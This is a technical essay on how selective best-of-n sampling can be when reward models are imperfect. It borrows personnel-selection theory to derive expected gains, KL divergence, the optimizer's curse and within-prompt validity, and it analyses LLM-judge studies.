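# How selective can best-of-n sampling be when the reward model is imperfect?

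## Best-of-n sampling as a hiring problem

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a second model called the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. The score stands in for human judgment, which would cost too much to collect for every response. The method is also called reranking or rejection sampling (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

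The method is crude, but it competes with more elaborate ones. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how it worked for WebGPT, an early question-answering model that browsed the web. Best-of-64 beat the version OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 gave a clear boost in human preference. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

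If the reward model were perfect, the only reason to stop raising n would be the extra compute. Because reward models are imperfect, someone choosing n is in the position of an employer who hires the top scorer on an imperfect test. Personnel psychologists have studied the employer's problem since the 1930s, and much of their theory also applies to best-of-n sampling.

### Where the scores come from

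Training a reward model usually starts from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, set out the standard model of these choices. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

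P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. A language model prompted to rate responses (an "LLM judge") does the same job without this training, and the same analysis applies.

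The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons do not determine a zero point. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt does not change any predicted preference. A score of 0.7 therefore means little except in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, which are the only scores best-of-n compares.

In a small example from Lambert, four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first. If these scores are on the scale of the formula above, its lead of 0.2 over the runner-up means there is only a 55% chance that an annotator would prefer it. Suppose a careful reader, with time to check everything, would rate the four responses 6, 5, 8 and 3 out of ten. A random pick would average 5.5, the reward model's pick gets 6, and the best response gets 8. The reward model has gained 0.5 of a possible 2.5 points, a *recovery* of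 20%. Recovery is this low even though the reward model swapped only the top two responses, because best-of-n uses only the top of the ranking.

The careful reader's rating plays the part of *true quality*, meaning whatever the person doing the selecting wants to maximise.

### Using the winner, or training on it

Reranking gives the user the winning response and leaves the language model unchanged. A developer can also collect the winning responses to many prompts and train the model further on them. Lambert reserves the name "rejection sampling" for this second use and describes four stages: choose the prompts and a reward model, generate several responses to each prompt, select the responses with the highest rewards, and fine-tune the model on them. Meta used a version of this method to train its Llama 2 chat models.

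Selecting training data, unlike reranking, requires choosing whether to compare responses within each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert's example has five prompts with four responses each. One rule selects the best response to each prompt. Another selects the five highest-scoring responses overall, which include two responses to the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. The second rule depends on comparing scores across prompts, but pairwise training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

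Two reward models can make the same best-of-n choices and still differ as filters for training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this difference can matter. They took six reward models and subtracted from each score the prompt's average score, which they estimated from separate responses. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, so every best-of-n choice stays the same. But when they kept the top 30% of a pool that spanned hundreds of prompts, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt-level part of the scores evidently carried information about quality that best-of-n cannot use.

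### The correspondence with hiring

Researchers in personnel selection study how well tests, interviews and work samples predict applicants' later job performance. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that employers can use to find the share of new hires who will be satisfactory. O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints them. An employer needs three numbers to use the tables: the share of present employees who are satisfactory, the selection ratio (hires divided by applicants), and the validity coefficient (the correlation between test score and job performance). When the validity coefficient is zero, the share of new hires who will be satisfactory equals the share of present employees who are, however many applicants the employer rejects.

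| Hiring | Best-of-n sampling |
| --- | --- |
| Applicant | One response |
| Applicants for one opening | The n responses to one prompt |
| Test score | Reward |
| Job performance (the "criterion") | True quality |
| Selection ratio | 1/n |
| Validity coefficient | Correlation ρ between reward and true quality among responses to the same prompt |

The last row specifies "among responses to the same prompt" because a judge's scores can track quality better across prompts than within them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) evaluated an LLM judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with true quality over all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. The overall correlation can be higher partly because the scores reflect which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one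 prompt. Relying on it would be like validating a hiring test on the applicants for every job in a company at once. Recovery in this benchmark was 21%, and the judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

A validity of 0.27 is within the range of common hiring methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports validities of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work sample tests, 0.31 for cognitive ability tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The comparison is loose, since the hiring figures include corrections for noise in performance ratings. Still, employers have long made useful decisions with predictors about this weak, using theory built for validities far below 1.

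### Where the analogy is weak

Employers have a limited number of applicants, so hiring offers little evidence on whether a test score still tracks performance when selection is as strict as best-of-n sampling can make it. The Taylor-Russell tables stop at a selection ratio of 0.05, or one hire for every twenty applicants. Best-of-64 has a selection ratio of 0.016, and Gao and colleagues ran one experiment up to n = 60,000. The mathematics carries over to these ratios only on the assumption that the score still tracks performance there.

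Best-of-n also keeps exactly one response from a small pool, whereas the classical formulas assume that the employer takes everyone above a cut-off from a large pool. The difference matters most at small n. With a selection ratio of one quarter and normally distributed scores, the top quarter of a very large pool averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of four draws averages only 1.03. At n = 64, the corresponding averages are closer, at 2.51 and 2.34.

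The most serious difference from hiring is that a developer can fine-tune a model on its highest-scoring responses, which is close to an employer raising the next generation of applicants on the answer key to its own test. Liu and colleagues point out that optimising a model against a reward model changes which responses it produces, and may favour kinds that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. A reward model that was accurate on the old responses may therefore be inaccurate on the new ones. Reranking avoids this problem because the responses always come from the same unchanged model, so the hiring analogy fits reranking much better than repeated rounds of rejection sampling.

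### How hard a given n selects

Reward scores have arbitrary units, so comparing one n with another requires a common scale. The hiring literature works in standard deviations. Let M_n, the *expected top score*, be the mean of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the rewards for a prompt are roughly normal, the winner's reward lies on average M_n standard deviations above the mean. In symbols,

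M_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Beyond small n the integral needs numerical methods or a lookup table, such as the one in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A University of Washington table has the same values for n = 4 and n = 16. For n = 1,000 one can evaluate the integral in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, which gives twice M_n.

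Machine learning researchers more often use the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs away from the original model's. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. It follows in a few steps:

1. Rank all possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it.
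2. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so selection makes a response at rank u that many times as likely as before.
3. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u.
4. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, and the formula drops out.

| n | Selection ratio | M_n (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
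| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Over this range, M_n stays within 10% of the square root of twice the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues plot quality against the square root of the KL divergence, so a reader can convert their horizontal axis into approximate standard deviations of selection.

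The KL formula relies on the assumption in Step 1 that no two draws coincide. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that when draws can coincide, the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, selection can at most make the good output certain. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for essays and long explanations, but it can be very inaccurate for multiple-choice letters.

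KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation.

### When to stop raising n

In the simplest hiring theory, the average gain in true quality is M_n times the validity times the spread of true quality. This gain keeps growing with n, but ever more slowly, as long as the validity is positive and constant. How selective to be then depends on when the actual gains become too small to justify more samples, when they disappear, and when they turn into losses.

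*When do gains become too small to justify more samples?* Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.74 to M_n with 12 more samples, while going from 64 to 1,000 adds 0.90 with 936 more. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats this trade-off between reward and computation as fundamental to best-of-n sampling. The trade-off would exist even with a perfect reward model, and the point at which to stop depends on how much computation each sample takes and how valuable a better response is.

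In the simple theory, the gains from greater selectivity never vanish, so if they do, the cause must lie outside the theory. The language model may be unable to produce anything better, as in the example with two outputs, where more samples can't improve on one good draw. Or the reward may stop tracking quality among the highest-scoring responses, even though it tracks quality well enough among ordinary ones. A correlation measured on typical responses can miss this completely.

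*Overoptimization* occurs when selecting harder on the score lowers true quality, so that a smaller n would have produced better responses. The *turning point* is the n at which average true quality peaks. Even without overoptimization, the winner's score usually overstates its quality, just as the top scorer on a noisy test usually turns out a little less impressive on the job, but the winner can still be the best choice on the evidence. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in experiments that used a large reward model as the measure of true quality, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes performance that rises and then falls as a common trend. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also warn that scaling up n can make responses worse. Normally distributed noise in the scores cannot cause this fall by itself, because under the assumptions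 of the simple theory more selection never lowers average quality. If quality does fall, one of those assumptions has failed, and anyone choosing a large n needs a way to find out which one before n reaches the turning point.

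## Estimating the gain from a given n

Anyone who knows roughly how well a reward model's scores track quality can estimate the gain from best-of-n before generating a single response. The estimate multiplies the validity ρ by the spread σ of true quality among responses to the same prompt, and then by the expected top score M_n:

expected gain = ρ · σ · M_n

The gain is the average quality of the selected response minus that of a random response. Suppose a careful reader's ratings of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the reward model's validity is 0.5. The gain from best-of-16 should then be 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.77, or about 1.3 points. The gain would be twice as large with a perfect reward model.

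### Deriving the formula

The derivation assumes that the scores of responses to a given prompt follow a normal distribution and that average quality rises linearly with score.

1. Measure each score by z, its distance above the prompt's mean score in standard deviations. The slope of the line is the covariance of quality and z divided by the variance of z. The covariance is ρσ and the variance is 1, so responses with score z have average quality μ + ρσz, where μ is the average quality of all responses to the prompt.
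2. Best-of-n chooses on scores alone. For someone who already knows the winner's score, the fact that it won adds no information about its quality, so its expected quality is still μ + ρσz.
3. Over many repetitions the winner's z averages M_n. Because the line is straight, the winners' average quality is the height of the line at that average, μ + ρσM_n. Subtracting μ leaves the formula.

The assumption of normal scores is weaker than it looks. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a developer could replace every score with the normal value at the same percentile and get the same winners. ρ would then be the correlation between quality and the converted scores. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption that expected quality rises linearly with the converted score, which cannot hold indefinitely on a bounded scale. For example, if responses average 7 out of 10 with σ = 1.5, a validity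 of 0.7 and n = 1,000 give a predicted quality of 10.4.

The formula gives an average, and individual results vary widely around it. With normally distributed quality, a validity of 0.5 and n = 16, the selected response is worse than the average response about one time in six.

The gain also varies by prompt. If a model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, σ is close to zero and selection gains almost nothing. The average gain over many prompts can be estimated by calculating ρσ for each prompt, averaging those products and multiplying by M_n. Averaging ρ and σ separately can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose half the prompts have ρ = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, while the other half have ρ = 0.1 and σ = 2. The average product is 0.275, but the product of the averages is 0.5, which would nearly double the predicted gain.

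### Gains at different n

The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations of true quality. Multiplying an entry by σ converts it into points on the quality scale.

| Validity ρ | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 2.27 |

Picking the best of 4 responses with a reward model of validity 0.7 gains slightly more than picking the best of 64 with one of validity 0.3. The gain is proportional to validity but depends on n only through M_n, which grows roughly like √(2 ln n).

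The square root comes from the shape of the normal curve. The best of n draws tends to land near the point that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Far from the mean, that probability falls off roughly like e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 log n). A short argument shows that M_n can never exceed this value. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest draw is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each draw, and that sum averages n·e^(t²/2). Since the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, e^(tM_n) ≤ n·e^(t²/2), so

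M_n ≤ (log n)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n), where it equals √(2 log n).

As a numerical estimate the bound is poor at the n most people use. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the true value is 1.03. At n = 64 it gives 2.88 instead of 2.34, and even at n = 1,000 it is still about 15% too high. For large n, a better shortcut comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, who fitted the following formula for n from 2 to 100 million:

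M_n ≈ (0.2069 · log(log n) + 0.942)⁴

It gives 3.24 at n = 1,000 and 4.28 at n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Sampling sixty times as many responses raises the predicted gain by only about a third.

Doubling the gain gets harder as n grows. Doubling the gain of best-of-4 takes about 32 responses, but doubling that of best-of-16 takes about 2,800. Doubling the reward model's validity instead would double the gain at every n.

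### How personnel psychologists got there

Early test users often judged a test by how accurately it predicted each person's performance. *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation* (Curtis, 1967), a study for the US Navy, describes two of their measures. One was r², the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for. The other was the "index of forecasting efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²), the proportion by which the test reduces the typical prediction error. By these measures, a test with a validity (r) of 0.5 scores 25% and 13%, and a much weaker test looks hardly worth giving.

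In 1939 Taylor and Russell asked instead what share of the people hired would turn out satisfactory. Suppose half of all applicants would be satisfactory, the employer hires one in ten, and the test has a validity of only 0.25. In the Taylor-Russell table that Curtis reprints, 67% of those hired are satisfactory, compared with 50% under random hiring. For this test r² is about 6% and the forecasting index about 3%, so neither would lead a reader to expect an improvement of that size.

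The tables also show that a test's usefulness depends on the share of applicants hired and the share who are satisfactory, as well as on its validity. With half the applicants satisfactory and a validity of 0.5, hiring one applicant in twenty gives 88% satisfactory hires, but hiring nineteen in twenty gives 52%. If the employer hires half the applicants with the same test, the share of satisfactory hires is 9% when 5% of applicants are satisfactory, 67% when 50% are, and 99% when 95% are.

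A pass rate is a natural measure when answers are either right or wrong, although selection cannot help on a prompt that the model never answers correctly. It is a poor measure for essays or explanations, because a response that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one.

Hubert Brogden, a US Army personnel researcher, measured average performance instead. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) defined the "selective efficiency" of a test as the gain over random selection divided by the gain from selecting on performance itself. This is the same as recovery. In a worked example, 51 people have performance scores between 1 and 7, with an average of 4. The 12 people selected using the predictor average 4.91, while the 12 best performers average 6.02. Selection with the predictor therefore gains 0.91 of a possible 2.02 points, an efficiency of 0.45.

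Brogden showed in 1946 that selective efficiency equals the validity coefficient when performance rises linearly with the test score and the two have distributions of the same shape. For best-of-n with normal scores and normal quality, selecting on true quality gains σM_n and selecting on the reward gains ρσM_n, so the selective efficiency is ρ. A reward model with a validity of 0.3 recovers 30% of the available gain whether n is 4 or 1,000, so its r² of 9% badly understates how useful it is.

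The same result appears in the theory appendix of *From Curiosity to Caution*, which models the reward as true quality plus an unrelated normal error. In this model, the fraction of the ideal gain that best-of-n loses depends only on the ratio of error variance to quality variance. If the two variances are equal, the validity is 1/√2 and best-of-n recovers about 71% of the ideal gain at every n. The absolute shortfall, (1 − ρ)σM_n, still grows with n, even as the chosen response improves.

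For the LLM judge that chose among four responses per prompt, recovery was 21%, about a fifth below the judge's validity, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. A failure of either of Brogden's conditions could explain the shortfall, and the condition on shapes is doubtful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses gold scores, which come from a reward model that stands in for true quality, and compares their distribution with a normal one for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. The scores depart systematically from normal, particularly in the tails.

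The estimate ρσM_n still holds when quality is not normally distributed, because its derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the quality distribution. But that shape affects the gain from perfect selection, which is the denominator of recovery. If quality has a thin upper tail, even a perfect selector finds few outstanding responses, so recovery is higher than ρ. A heavy upper tail makes recovery lower than ρ.

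To check for such departures, Brogden also suggested computing the efficiency at many cut-offs and plotting it against the share of people selected. In an artificial example with a correlation of 0.515, the efficiency varied considerably between cut-offs, which cannot be seen from the correlation alone. The best-of-n version is a plot of recovery against n, which should be flat under the simple theory. How meaningful the plot is depends on the quality scale, however. Brogden warned that the units must represent equal increments, so that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 8 to 9. That is reasonable for the number of objects a worker produces, but harder to establish for ratings.

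In 1965 J. C. Naylor and L. C. Shine published a table that gives the average performance of the people selected, in standard deviations. *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*, a reprint in a human resources textbook, lists the inputs as the validity, the selection ratio and the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The average is the validity times the height, divided by the selection ratio. For the employer who hires one in ten, the height is 0.1755, so the people hired score 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the test. With a validity of 0.25, they perform 0.44 standard deviations above the mean on the job. This is the best-of-n formula with a different selection term replacing M_n. The older methods are still used, and Gempp (2026), in *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection*, implements all of them in a free R package.

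### Why the tables overstate gains from small pools

Looking up a selection ratio of 0.10 in the Naylor-Shine table overestimates the gain from best-of-10. The top tenth of a very large pool averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten draws averages 1.54.

The difference arises because ten draws do not always include exactly one response from the top tenth of the distribution. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, they include none, and the winner falls below the fixed cut-off. With probability 26% they include two or more, but best-of-n keeps only one. The winner in these pools is better than the average response above the cut-off, but not by enough to make up for the pools that had none.

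The tables overstate the gain by 23% at n = 4, 14% at n = 10, 7% at n = 64 and 4% at n = 1,000. They also overstate pass rates. In the Taylor-Russell case with a validity of 0.25, the best of ten applicants is satisfactory about 65% of the time, not 67%. The tables are good enough for a rough estimate at n = 64 or more, but there is little reason to use them if a lookup table for M_n is available.

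### Why the winner's score overstates its quality

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is M_3, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The errors average zero over all three options, but choosing the highest estimate favors options whose values were overestimated.

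The disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ in quality, because quality then has more influence on which one is chosen. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of the original simulation results after finding an error in the model that produced them, and the corrected results show the same pattern.

For best-of-n, the overstatement is easy to calculate if the reward is on the same scale as quality. Let the reward equal true quality plus an independent normal error, and let s be the standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt. The validity is then σ/s, and ρ² is the share of the variance in rewards that comes from real differences in quality. The winner's reward lies on average sM_n above the mean, while its quality lies only ρσM_n above it, which equals ρ²sM_n. The winner keeps a fraction ρ² of its apparent advantage and loses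 the rest:

expected overstatement = (1 − ρ²) · s · M_n

If σ = 1 point and s = 2 points, the validity is 0.5. With 16 responses, the winner is then on average 3.5 points above the mean in reward and 0.9 points above the mean in quality. The gap between these gains grows with n, from 1.5 points at n = 4 to 3.5 points at n = 64, but the winner's quality also continues to improve. A widening gap therefore does not prove overoptimization.

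The fraction ρ² applies only when rewards and quality share a scale. They usually don't, so it is safer to work in standard deviations. A winner whose reward is 2 standard deviations above the prompt's mean reward has an expected quality 2ρ standard deviations above the prompt's mean quality. It is easy to confuse ρ with ρ², and at a validity of ρ = 0.3 this changes the answer by a factor of more than three.

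The remedy is to shrink the winner's score toward the mean. With rewards on the quality scale, the corrected estimate is

estimated quality = mean + ρ² · (reward − mean)

Statisticians usually derive this from a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the values. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper took this approach, as did a paper he coauthored a year later. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated method for improving prompts, applies the same kind of shrinkage to the gains of the prompts it promoted. The noise in each measurement was larger than the spread of the true effects, so the correction removed more than half of each gain's distance from the mean.

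Hu and Tang tested the correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, which Hu and Tang scored on a small set of questions and on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions in the small set, the winning version's advantage over the average proposal was only 1% to 51% as large on the held-out questions, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang then estimated this shrinkage factor from the small-set results alone. In one run, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and applying the estimated factor brought the average to within 0.6 points of the held-out result.

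This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when errors come from a small sample of test questions, since those errors are close to the random noise that the theory assumes. A reward model's errors may be systematic, for example if it favours long answers, and the experiment is not evidence that shrinkage handles those equally well. Even with nearly random errors, the normal model underestimated the curse where the true effects had heavy tails, and the shrinkage factor from any single run was imprecise.

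Hu and Tang's model also includes an error that all candidates in a round share. In best-of-n, this happens when the reward model overrates every response to a prompt. The shared error doesn't change which response is chosen, but it does bias the estimate of how good that response is. Shrinking toward the prompt's average reward doesn't remove this bias, which requires outside information about how good the responses to that prompt are on average.

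This correction may be unnecessary for reranking alone. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that someone who cares only about the true outcome needs to pick the right option but doesn't need an accurate estimate of its value. If the same shrinkage factor applies to every response to a prompt, the correction doesn't change their ranking. The corrected value matters when a developer uses it for another decision, such as whether the answer is good enough to show to a user.

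Shrinking scores toward the mean can change which response ranks highest when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the mean reward is 5, and one response scores 9 with a shrinkage factor of 0.25 while another scores 8 with a factor of 0.5. Their corrected values are 6 and 6.5, so the second response is the better choice, although ordinary best-of-n would pick the first.

### The value of one more response

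Sampling one more response changes the winner only if the new response scores higher. If expected quality rises with the score, that change is an improvement on average. This holds despite the optimizer's curse, because the new winner's expected quality is still higher after shrinkage.

With a validity of 0.5, a fifth response adds 0.067 standard deviations of quality, a seventeenth adds 0.014 and a sixty-fifth adds 0.003. With a validity of 0.05, the thousandth response adds about 0.000014. These amounts depend on scores being normally distributed and expected quality rising linearly with the score. Even without those assumptions, more selection cannot lower average quality as long as expected quality never falls as the score rises. Under the assumptions of the simple theory, any positive validity makes every extra response worth having if it costs nothing to generate and score.

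## Measuring the reward model's validity for choosing between responses

Accurately predicting the gain from best-of-n requires an accurate estimate of the validity ρ, which developers rarely have. They usually have the correlation between scores and reference ratings over a whole dataset, or the share of benchmark pairs in which the reward model scored the better response higher. Both can differ greatly from ρ.

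### Why the correlation must come from within prompts

Let S be the reward score and Q the true quality of response i to prompt x. Each splits into the prompt's average and the response's deviation from it:

S_xi = S̄_x + s_xi

Q_xi = Q̄_x + q_xi

The averages are the same for all responses to a prompt, so they affect neither the choice nor the gain. Selection uses only the deviations, and ρ is the correlation between s and q.

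The overall correlation mixes the averages back in. Let b_S and b_Q be the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that lie between prompts, and let r_between be the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages. Then

r_overall = √(b_S · b_Q) · r_between + √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_Q)) · ρ

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the 5,000-prompt study, found an overall correlation of 0.47 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. The formula therefore gives the between-prompt correlation a weight of 0.77 and the within-prompt correlation a weight of 0.22, so agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47. With the same prompt averages, a judge that could not choose between responses at all would still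 have reached an overall correlation of 0.41, and a judge that chose perfectly would have reached only 0.63.

The weights depend on the dataset. Landesberg also analysed 512 maths prompts with 32 responses each, every one either right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts, and the overall correlation (0.38) was much closer to the within-prompt correlation (0.30).

Recalibrating the scores does not help, since best-of-n uses only their order. Landesberg fitted increasing functions to convert five judges' scores into estimates of the reference rating. The overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

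### What the 5,000-prompt study measured

The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one came from that model with a different system prompt, and one came from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score, and the study broke these ties at random. The 21% recovery must therefore have come almost entirely from excluding the weaker responses before choosing randomly among the rest.

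A 20-level scale does not necessarily lower recovery this much. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that recovery fell from 58% with continuous scores to 55% with 20 levels and 41% with five. The real judge's ties lowered recovery more because the judge gave similar responses the same few scores.

The dataset also contained a fifth response to each prompt, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote under instructions to be unhelpful. Including these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%. Both rose because GPT-5 got 98% of the comparisons involving an unhelpful response right. It still got 68% of the untied comparisons between the other four right. Models seldom write responses this bad unless instructed to, so including them overstates the reward model's validity for best-of-n.

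The study's biggest weakness is its reference ratings, which Landesberg took from an earlier data release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to use the same prompts and responses, and its reference ratings came from GPT-5. If these are the same ratings, the later study compared GPT-5 with itself and used no human ratings. A correlation of 0.27 between two sets of scores from one model would be strangely low. GPT-5 also recovered 80% of the possible gain in a 40-prompt follow-up. The 21% is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 judges responses. The difference between overall and within-prompt correlations is better supported, because it appeared with every judge Landesberg tried.

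Ordinary best-of-n also draws all its responses from one model, whereas this study compared responses from several configurations. Landesberg ran a pilot that was closer to normal use, with four responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. However, 24 prompts are far too few to establish that recovery is near zero. The 95% interval for recovery in the main study was about ±2 points with 5,000 prompts, which implies roughly ±30 points with 24. The pilot is therefore compatible with a true recovery of 29%, the value that Brogden's result predicts.

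### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

If a judge gives two responses the same score, a developer can show it both and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21% to 61%. Among the pairs that had tied on separate scores although the reference ratings differed, the direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many responses to which it had given identical scores. (The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad response, so both recovery figures are somewhat flattering.)

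The results for best-of-4 conflict. Landesberg first combined the comparisons already available for 3,741 prompts, ranking responses by their wins, and got a recovery of 51% against 21% for separate scores. Almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six on new samples, comparisons did worse than scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
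| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. With so few prompts, these differences could be partly due to chance, and I would not generalize from either result. Success in best-of-2 did not carry over reliably even to best-of-4, so a developer considering comparisons would need to test them at the n the system will use.

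### Testing Brogden's result on five judges

Landesberg also had five judges score the responses to a shared sample of 500 prompts. This gives a rough test of Brogden's result that, under suitable conditions, recovery equals validity.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
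| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation is always within six points of recovery, while the overall correlation overstates recovery by 11 to 23 points. Oddly, the overall correlation puts the judges in the right order of recovery, but the within-prompt correlation swaps GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Either could have been used to rank these judges, but the within-prompt correlation is clearly better for predicting how much a judge will gain.

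The results from five judges are enough to rule out some alternatives to recovery equaling ρ. If recovery were ρ², for example, GPT-4.1-mini would have recovered 22% instead of 44%. But the results can't distinguish ρ from 0.9ρ, because each recovery figure is uncertain by about seven points either way. The five tests also aren't independent, since all the judges scored the same responses and were compared against the same ratings. If those ratings came from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is a related model. Every judge chose among four responses, so the table contains no evidence on whether recovery stays constant as n grows.

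The judge's shortfall from Brogden's prediction in the main study is probably real. The 95% intervals, 0.234 to 0.297 for the within-prompt correlation and 18.9% to 23.3% for recovery, do not quite overlap. The many ties are a likely cause of the shortfall.

### Converting pairwise accuracy into a correlation

Many evaluations report only pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. If scores and quality are jointly normal within a prompt, accuracy a on random pairs converts directly into a correlation:

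ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2))

The derivation is short:

1. Draw two responses to the same prompt, and take the difference in their scores and the difference in their quality. These differences are also jointly normal, with the same correlation ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign.
2. After rescaling, picture the differences as the positions of one random point along two axes. The angle θ between the axes satisfies cos θ = ρ, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.
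3. The signs disagree when the point lies in either of two wedges, each with angle θ. Together they take up a fraction θ/π of the circle, so a = 1 − θ/π.
4. Solving for ρ gives cos(π(1 − a)), which is the same as sin(π(a − 1/2)).

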